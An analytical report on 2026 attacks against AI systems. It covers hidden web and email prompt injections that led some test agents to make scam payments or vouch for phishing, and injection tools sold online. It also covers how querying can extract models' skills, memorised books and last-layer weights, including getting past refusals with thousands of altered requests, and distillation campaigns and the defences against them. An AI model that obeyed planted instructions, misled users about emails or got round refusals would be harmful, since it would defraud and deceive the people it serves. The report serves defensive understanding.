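In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a more plausible way to get money from agents. A site posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. Its owner filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error might find it. In hidden text, the owner told the agent that it could fix the error by buying a $3 licence key. The page accepted cards or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and gave those who paid in cryptocurrency a worthless key. Human visitors saw the same offer, so the scammer could profit from them too.

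A small payment is easier to justify as part of a programming task than a $5,000 transfer. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low price may also help the scam avoid fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. But the scammer would have to fool a thousand agents to collect $3,000, so getting the page into search results matters a lot.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in an isolated test environment with each of 26 models. Four made the payment: two older Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test showed that the page could work on a poorly protected agent, but not that it had taken anyone's money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount requested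 on the page. Zscaler thinks the larger payments may have come from earlier attacks.

That distinction can get lost as a story spreads. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report contains no evidence that any AI agent's user lost money. Anyone who counts database entries to estimate the harm from prompt injection could therefore count this attempt as a successful theft.

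Zscaler also found a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told AI systems to rank the fake site first in searches for the real one. None of the 26 models trusted the fake site when they could also see the real one. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. Zscaler doesn't identify anyone who lost money through the fake site, but an assistant that recommended it could lead a user to hand over login details.

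Scammers can also reach agents through fake add-ons. An add-on is a tool or set of instructions that a user installs to give an agent new abilities. The closest example in these reports is a group of ten projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They were disguised as tools for jobs such as booking restaurants, applying for visas and checking facts, and each linked to a website with an injection. All ten belonged to one account, with a name that suggested they were utilities for agents.

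Zscaler reports malicious instructions on the linked websites. It does not say that the projects' own code was harmful, and it gives no download count. One of the linked sites, which tried to make agents buy running shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's March report, so the operation had been running for at least four months. Its owner presumably still thought it was worth the effort.

### Injection tools for sale

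Criminals who can't write their own prompt injections may now be able to rent tools that do it. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people developing and advertising these tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Several news stories in August covered the same research as Tarre's 30 July article, so they don't add independent evidence.

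An advert shows that a seller expects to find customers, but not that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate what they sell. At $150 a month, a subscriber would need 50 successful $3 payments each month to break even, so the tools make more sense for someone who hopes to steal valuable data or redirect a company's payments.

### Emails with two readers

Email offers both of those opportunities, and the web sweeps could not cover it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda, an email security company, analysed. Phishing emails are meant to trick recipients into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. The email in this campaign looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It had a locked attachment, which is harder for security software to inspect, and gave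 the password in the message.

The email also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might persuade them to open it by describing it as genuine or urgent in a summary of the inbox. This can work even if the assistant doesn't have permission to send money or read files, because the user only has to believe its false claim.

Phishing is already profitable, and a phisher who has written an email and found a way past the spam filter can add a hidden paragraph with little extra work. The original trick can still work if the assistant ignores the paragraph. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task for changing a supplier's payment details. A single employee who followed it could send the attacker far more money than a web page could collect in $3 payments.

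Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already mentioned prompt injection in July 2025, in a passage promoting the company's email protection.

### Is the low sophistication still true?

Google's description still fits most injections on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and almost all of them told the model to abandon its task. Sewani sees shared templates as a sign of organised tools, but they may also come from people copying a well-known phrase, or from one owner repeating a message across a large site. One template in Khodayari and colleagues' collection appeared on 1,463 pages but only two sites, so a few site owners could account for much of the 32% rise Google reported.

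The security companies were looking for the worst cases, so we can't infer much about the average from their reports. But the reports show that some injectors were more capable than Google's summary suggests. The advert with 24 injections predates Google's report, and the fake documentation described by Zscaler combined search manipulation, a believable pretext and a way to collect the money. The phishers described by Barracuda tried to exploit the user's trust in the assistant, which doesn't require a technically advanced injection. Skill at writing injections may therefore be a poor guide to the danger, because a simple injection can do more damage than an advanced one if it reaches an assistant with access to something valuable.

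Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The ten linked projects Zscaler found come closer, since a single operator seems to have built several scams around the same idea. Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents became more useful targets and criminals automated more of their work. The later reports fit that prediction, but their methods and sources differ, so they can't show how fast attacks have grown.

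None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data to a planted injection. Some thefts could easily go unnoticed, especially a $3 payment that an agent made with its user's permission, and a company might keep a larger loss quiet. But a confirmed victim would be good publicity for a security company, and none had presented one by October, which suggests that successful thefts were still uncommon, or at least hard to trace to the hidden text.

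## What can a data scraper extract from a model by querying it?

"Scraping" can mean three different activities, and only two of them are attacks on a model:

- **Harvesting answers:** someone collects a model's replies in bulk and trains another model on them.
- **Drawing out memorised text:** someone gets a model to reproduce passages or personal details from its training data.
- **Crawling websites:** a program copies web pages, often to build a training set.

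When websites are scraped for training data, the scraper is often an AI developer. The New York Times, for example, has sued Microsoft and OpenAI, accusing them of using its articles to train models without permission. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) counted only two US lawsuits over training that courts had decided by January 2026, and this was not one of them. A developer can therefore be defending its own scraping in court while trying to stop competitors from scraping its models.

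### Training a student on a teacher's answers

In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one that trains on them is the student. The training is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers in place of examples written by people. It adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives the teacher's answers a higher probability. For one prompt and one answer, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is:

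L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and θ is the student's weights. p(…) is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer, and Σₜ sums over all the tokens in the answer. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 10% adds about 2.3 to the loss, one at 50% adds about 0.7, and one at 100% adds nothing.

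The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so the scraper needs only the text of the answers.

A scraper can also target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026). For example, a scraper who wants a good programming model can send only programming tasks. The student's abilities also depend partly on how many outputs the scraper obtains and how much computing power is available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

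Developers distil other organisations' models as well as their own. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2's Olmo models are distilled from a mix of open and closed ones. The article describes distillation through closed APIs as a grey area.

### Answers, probabilities and reasoning

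A finished answer gives the student model only the tokens the teacher model produced, without showing what else the teacher might have written or how the teacher solved the problem.

Token probabilities supply the alternatives. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "doctor" a 70% probability and "physician" 25%. A student that trains on one answer sees only "doctor". If the scraper has the probabilities, the student can learn that "physician" would also have been a good choice. The loss then compares the two models over the whole vocabulary:

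L(θ) = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here, v stands for each token that could come next, and q is the teacher's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Without the teacher's probabilities, a scraper would have to send the same prompt many times to see how the answers vary. But scrapers of commercial models rarely get the probabilities for every token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no production API that returned a score for every token, although some gave probabilities for the few most likely ones.

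A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working through a task, before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* points out that a trace can reveal information withheld from the answer. It may include intermediate results, checks and abandoned approaches. The scraper puts the trace in front of the answer and trains the student to produce both, with the same loss as before. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, it gives the student only a few tokens to learn from, while the trace may provide thousands, including steps that work on other problems.

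### OpenAI's test of exact traces

OpenAI shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning and hides the exact traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much difference hiding the traces makes. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the experiment's design and scores.

The teacher, an "Astra-class" model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. The researchers trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that a customer would see and another copy on the exact traces. They then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro, which also tests cybersecurity skills.

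| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the setting that let the students reason longest, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. With about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, and the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% while the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. This may be because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which is a disadvantage when it has to stop early.

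OpenAI concludes that hiding exact traces limits how much skill a scraper can copy, and the scores at full length support this. But hiding traces is a weak barrier by itself, because a scraper who gets only summaries can make up much of the difference with further training. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries did better on both tests than the student trained on exact traces had done before it.

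Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test defences straight after distillation, whereas a real attacker would keep training the student. In their experiments, once reinforcement learning followed, data that was easy to get from current APIs improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to keep its traces secret, still found a gap of 8 to 10 percentage points at full length, but its reinforcement learning was light, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. OpenAI says it will repeat the test with other students and training methods.

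### Why the copy usually falls short

Even the better student was far behind the best models. Gooding (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against the student's 36.0%. The test conditions may have differed, and the teacher may not have been this exact model, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

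Such gaps have several causes. The scraper sees the teacher's behaviour only on the prompts it sent, and the student has to generalise from those to everything else. The student may also be smaller than the teacher or have weaker pretraining, so it may imitate the style of the teacher's reasoning without being able to carry out the reasoning itself. Long tasks add another difficulty, because the student is trained to continue text that the teacher generated, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake may lead to a situation that never came up in the teacher's answers, which makes further mistakes more likely.

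The gap between student and teacher can be much smaller on a narrow skill, because a scraper can cover most of the skill with enough prompts. Further training with reinforcement learning can also take the student past the teacher's level on tasks where a program can check the result.

The student model may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. If the scraper collects only helpful answers to programming questions, the student's training data contains no examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can therefore produce a capable model without matching safety measures. A scraper who wanted the safeguards would have to deliberately collect refusals too.

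### Text that a model has memorised

Scrapers can also recover some of a model's training text. If a passage appears many times in the training data, the model may learn to reproduce it almost exactly. Researchers call this "memorisation" and use the term "extraction" for recovering the passage.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the standard test, in which a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 word for word. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per token, it would succeed about 61% of the time. An exact match is therefore good evidence of memorisation unless the text is very predictable, such as a list of numbers in order.

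Data scrapers could extract memorised text from early chatbots quite easily. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that simple, repetitive inputs could get past ChatGPT's safeguards and make it reproduce training data verbatim. Developers have since trained their models to refuse some requests for such text and added output filters.

Open-weight models have no such filters when a researcher runs them directly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were to correctly continue passages from throughout many books. For some books, Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised about ten times the researchers' worst-case estimate. When the researchers then tried to reconstruct whole books, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced some almost word for word from a short opening passage. They warn that a model may be able to continue many separate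 passages of a book without being able to produce the whole book in one go.

Ahmed and colleagues tried the same thing on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until the model complied. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The last column includes only long stretches that matched the book almost exactly.

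| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The researchers tested 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. Newer models have replaced all four. But in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems.

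Buying the novel is much easier than extracting it, so these results matter mainly for legal reasons. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court ruled that both the extracted text and the memorised version inside the model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. In the two US cases decided by then, the judges found that training can be fair use, within limits, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. Evidence of extraction could change that argument, although a court might consider whether the extraction took one plain request or 5,179 altered ones.

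Extracted personal data is harder to verify than book text. The researchers could check every line against their copies of the books, but someone who extracts a stranger's phone number usually has nothing to compare it with, and models often produce plausible numbers that belong to nobody. An attacker can still check some details elsewhere, and even a few correct ones may harm the people they describe.

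### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a model was trained on a particular record. The attacker already has the record, so the secret is whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on the files of cancer patients, showing that someone's file was included would reveal that person's diagnosis.

The usual clue is the loss, because a model tends to give a higher probability to text it has trained on. A low loss isn't enough, since any model finds a well-known proverb easy to predict. An attacker can correct for this with a second model that probably never saw the record:

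score = loss of the second model − loss of the target model

A high score suggests that the target model predicts the text better than the text's general predictability would explain. But the difference may be tiny if the record appeared only once among trillions of training tokens, and a high score may only mean that the second model is worse at that kind of text. The score can therefore be misleading for an individual record, even if the method beats guessing on average.

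The attacker also needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to text the attacker supplies. OpenAI's API once returned these, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the company had removed the option. Without these probabilities, an attacker can test whether the model will complete the record. A long exact completion is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failure shows very little, because models don't memorise most of their training data.

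### Recovering one layer of a model

By querying a model, a scraper can collect outputs to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation, or extract text it memorised from its training data. Carlini and colleagues showed that a scraper can also recover some of a model's weights. They did this with a commercial model by exploiting the arithmetic of its last layer.

The earlier layers of a language model turn the whole context into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

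scores = W × g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state, and W is the grid of weights in the last layer, with one row for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The LLaMA models, for instance, had 32,000 tokens but hidden states of at most 8,192 numbers.

This limits the scores that the model can produce. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden state has two numbers, each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane because only two numbers can vary. Someone who collected enough points could detect the plane and work out its angle, which depends on W.

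The attack does this with thousands of dimensions:

1. The attacker collects the scores for many random prompts.
2. At first, each new set of scores points in a new direction. After h prompts, every new set is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals the size of the hidden state. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, this happened at about 2,048, the correct figure.
3. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the directions themselves. The result is W multiplied by an unknown grid of h × h numbers.

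The APIs returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens. But a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers used it to push a few tokens at a time into the returned list, and so worked out the relative scores of the whole vocabulary.

In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", researchers recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with OpenAI's permission and for about $4 and $12 in API fees. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden state, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the last layers of these two models would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed the hidden-state sizes and asked the researchers not to publish them.

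OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed was to forbid customers from using logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same request, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. Such changes inconvenience customers with legitimate uses for these settings, such as keeping a model's output to a fixed format.

### What querying cannot reveal

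The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it would hold 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4%). The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it. Those layers contain non-linear steps, so their outputs don't lie on a simple plane that an attacker could find. Earlier methods for recovering entire networks worked only on much smaller and simpler ones.

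Even unlimited queries can't reveal a model's exact weights, because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, reordering the numbers in the hidden state and rearranging the connected weights to match would make no difference that a user could detect. This is why Carlini and colleagues could recover W only multiplied by an unknown matrix.

A scraper also can't recover training text that left no distinct trace in the weights. It can't recover the developer's training code or unreleased research either, unless the model has access to them. Asking the model about any of these is unreliable because it may invent an answer. An attacker who wants the exact weights of a closed model has to steal the files. A competitor may not need them, since a model trained on the closed model's outputs can do useful work with different weights.

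## Who harvests frontier models at scale, and can they be stopped?

In 2026, US developers and government agencies accused a growing number of Chinese AI companies of running adversarial distillation campaigns. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which is a target of these campaigns and competes with the companies it accuses.

### The February campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models.

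MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges, aimed at programming and tool use. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, made over 3.4 million exchanges aimed at a wider range of skills, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

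DeepSeek made only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, but it used some of them for more than collecting answers to copy. It had Claude grade work against a list of criteria, and could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also asked for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

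Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies reached it through resale proxies. A proxy service opens many accounts, sends its customers' requests through them and passes the answers back. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a US law and policy site. The proxies often pay with stolen credit cards or use API keys stolen from real companies, so some of the traffic seems to come from legitimate customers.

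### Larger campaigns since then

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives volumes for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | How the company used Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models, and got help with its own AI research |
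| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered some Kimi customers with Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Forwarded some customers' programming requests and collected Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned up reasoning, and graded training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude |

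These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and not every exchange produced a new training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Moonshot and DeepSeek got varied, realistic prompts without writing them by forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. Such requests are harder to recognise than a bulk campaign because they come from people doing real work. They also contain those people's data. Anthropic found login details for a Russian government database in the requests that DeepSeek forwarded, and surveillance footage from Chengdu, China, in those that Moonshot forwarded.

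Closing accounts can't stop all harvesting, as the remaining two companies show. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' traffic. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect conversations.

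### Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI also published reports in February. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that all three companies had described distillation by Chinese firms and that Anthropic's account was the most detailed. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI reported attempts to recreate its whole training process. OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models.

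On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to obtain its models' protected reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the campaign began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

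### Why limits on single accounts fail

A provider could limit how many requests each account may send. But if a harvester wants N exchanges and the limit is L per account, the harvester simply needs this many accounts:

accounts needed = N / L

With a limit of 500 exchanges per account, the 16 million exchanges in February would have required 32,000 accounts, not many more than the three companies already had. A limit of 100 would have required 160,000 accounts, but it would also shut out ordinary programmers whose coding agents send a new request after every step.

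The averages in the reported campaigns were often low. The table includes an earlier count of Alibaba's activity from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes the letter.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 to 690 in total |
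| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | About 28 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,120, or 25 a day |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 850 in a day |
| Moonshot's forwarded customers, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56, or fewer than 6 a day |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

The first row has a range because the three companies' separate minimums add up to 16.55 million. The row also obscures large differences between the companies. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts in that campaign, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. A per-account limit might have caught those accounts, or Alibaba's on its busiest day, but it could not have caught accounts that sent four prompts each.

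A provider has to look for signs that connect accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to a particular organisation so it can act against them all together.

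### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions and has explained in general terms how it made them. For the February campaigns, it compared IP addresses, technical details attached to requests, and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used the request details to trace DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans.

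A match with named employees is good evidence if it is accurate. The match with MiniMax's plans is weaker evidence, since several companies may be working on the same kind of product. Anthropic did not publish the addresses, account records or names, so outsiders can't check any of these links. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so knowing that an account belongs to a proxy is not enough to show which customer sent a request.

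The September report is more convincing because it describes in more detail what the companies did with Claude. SenseTime, for instance, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which would have let Anthropic's investigators see the purpose of the work. Even so, readers have to trust Anthropic's interpretation of private logs.

OpenAI published much less. Johnson notes that its post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for blaming Moonshot, and that OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Withholding details can be reasonable, because a harvester who knows what exposed an account can avoid the same mistake. But OpenAI could have described the type of evidence, as Anthropic did, without revealing much. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

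None of this shows how much the harvested answers improved Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the central question about the February accusations. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the companies collected, so the companies probably benefited. Measuring the improvement directly would require retraining one of the Chinese models without the harvested data, which only its developer could do.

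### The joint advisory and its dates

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusations official. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). Anthropic's September report also names all of these except StepFun. The advisory doesn't name Xiaomi or SenseTime.

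The agencies go further than Anthropic by claiming that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They may have classified evidence for both claims. But when they list the US models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot each supposedly copied, they don't say how they know.

The DeepSeek list also conflicts with the agencies' own dates. They say DeepSeek copied 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September.

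R1 is an even bigger problem because DeepSeek released it in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list. Of the models listed, only some of the GPT-4 family were available before R1.

DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first releases, so the agencies may have meant the later versions too. That could explain Claude 3.7, but not GPT-5, because the stated period ended in mid-2025. Most likely, someone drafting the advisory carelessly combined models from a longer investigation under one date range. The mistake makes the advisory poor evidence that distillation produced the original R1, the model that first drew wide attention to the company, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

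The dates also weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of harvested data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which appeared in December 2024, before most of the listed models existed.

The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers without a proxy or a fake account. This entry therefore doesn't belong in a list of restricted capabilities that a company extracted.

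### Is distillation theft?

In May, a rebuttal from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that US companies and officials have recast as "intellectual property theft" and a threat to national security. This is a reasonable objection to treating the technique itself as sinister, but it doesn't settle the more serious accusation that particular companies used fake accounts to get around another company's rules.

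US companies have also distilled one another's models. Interconnects quotes from the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk began his answer by saying that AI companies generally do this. The article treats xAI's distillation of OpenAI's technology as established.

The most damaging objection for the US labs is that they built their models from other people's work, often without permission. *distilling the arguments down*, an article on AI and copyright, points out that authors and AI companies make the same complaint, that someone used their output to build a competing product. When OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in early 2025, the news site 404 Media ran the headline "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". Authors also accused Anthropic of downloading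 books in bulk from pirate libraries, and it settled their lawsuit in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic answers that the harvesters broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, usually with the help of fraud. It also warns that student models lack Claude's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. In its experiments, a student model could gain dangerous abilities in these areas even when the harvested exchanges contained little about them.

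The safety argument deserves to be taken seriously whatever Anthropic did with books, because a dangerous model is no safer when the developer of the model it was distilled from has behaved badly. But the argument applies equally to a US company that distils a rival's model and releases the result with weak safeguards. It concerns what developers release, so it doesn't show that anybody stole anything.

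The law is unsettled, and the labs' position is weaker than the word "theft" suggests. Toner told the Senate that the three US companies regarded the campaigns as violations of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Copyright may not help them much, because US law protects works by human authors and a model's answers do not clearly qualify. Authors therefore have a stronger copyright claim than the labs do. A company that trained on the models' answers could also use the labs' own defence in copyright cases, that training on protected text can be fair use.

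Paying with a stolen credit card or using a stolen API key is a much clearer offence. But Anthropic mostly attributes these acts to the proxy services, so a case against a lab might depend on what the lab knew about the service it used.

### How much have the defences achieved?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it may not apply to ordinary answers, which distillers can also train on.

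The difference between a 90% and a 99% reduction matters at this scale. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90% would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns together, while cutting them by 99% would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can't count harvesting it fails to detect, so the true reduction may be smaller than the measured one.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the financial journalist 许, describes Anthropic's defences against distillation in more detail. Like OpenAI, Anthropic shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the full reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September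 they have had to pay for most blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

OpenAI reported its own results on 20 November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (DoNews, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, adds that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

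At a 54.0% success rate, an attacker needs about two attempts for each success, and at 0.2% about 500. If every attempt had the same chance, a large collection would therefore take far more attempts at the lower rate. But OpenAI measured these rates in internal tests, and a harvester can look for a method that works and then repeat it. Anthropic saw one lab send over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then use the few that worked in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked, the lab would have 24. The provider would then have to notice and block those techniques before the lab had collected much.

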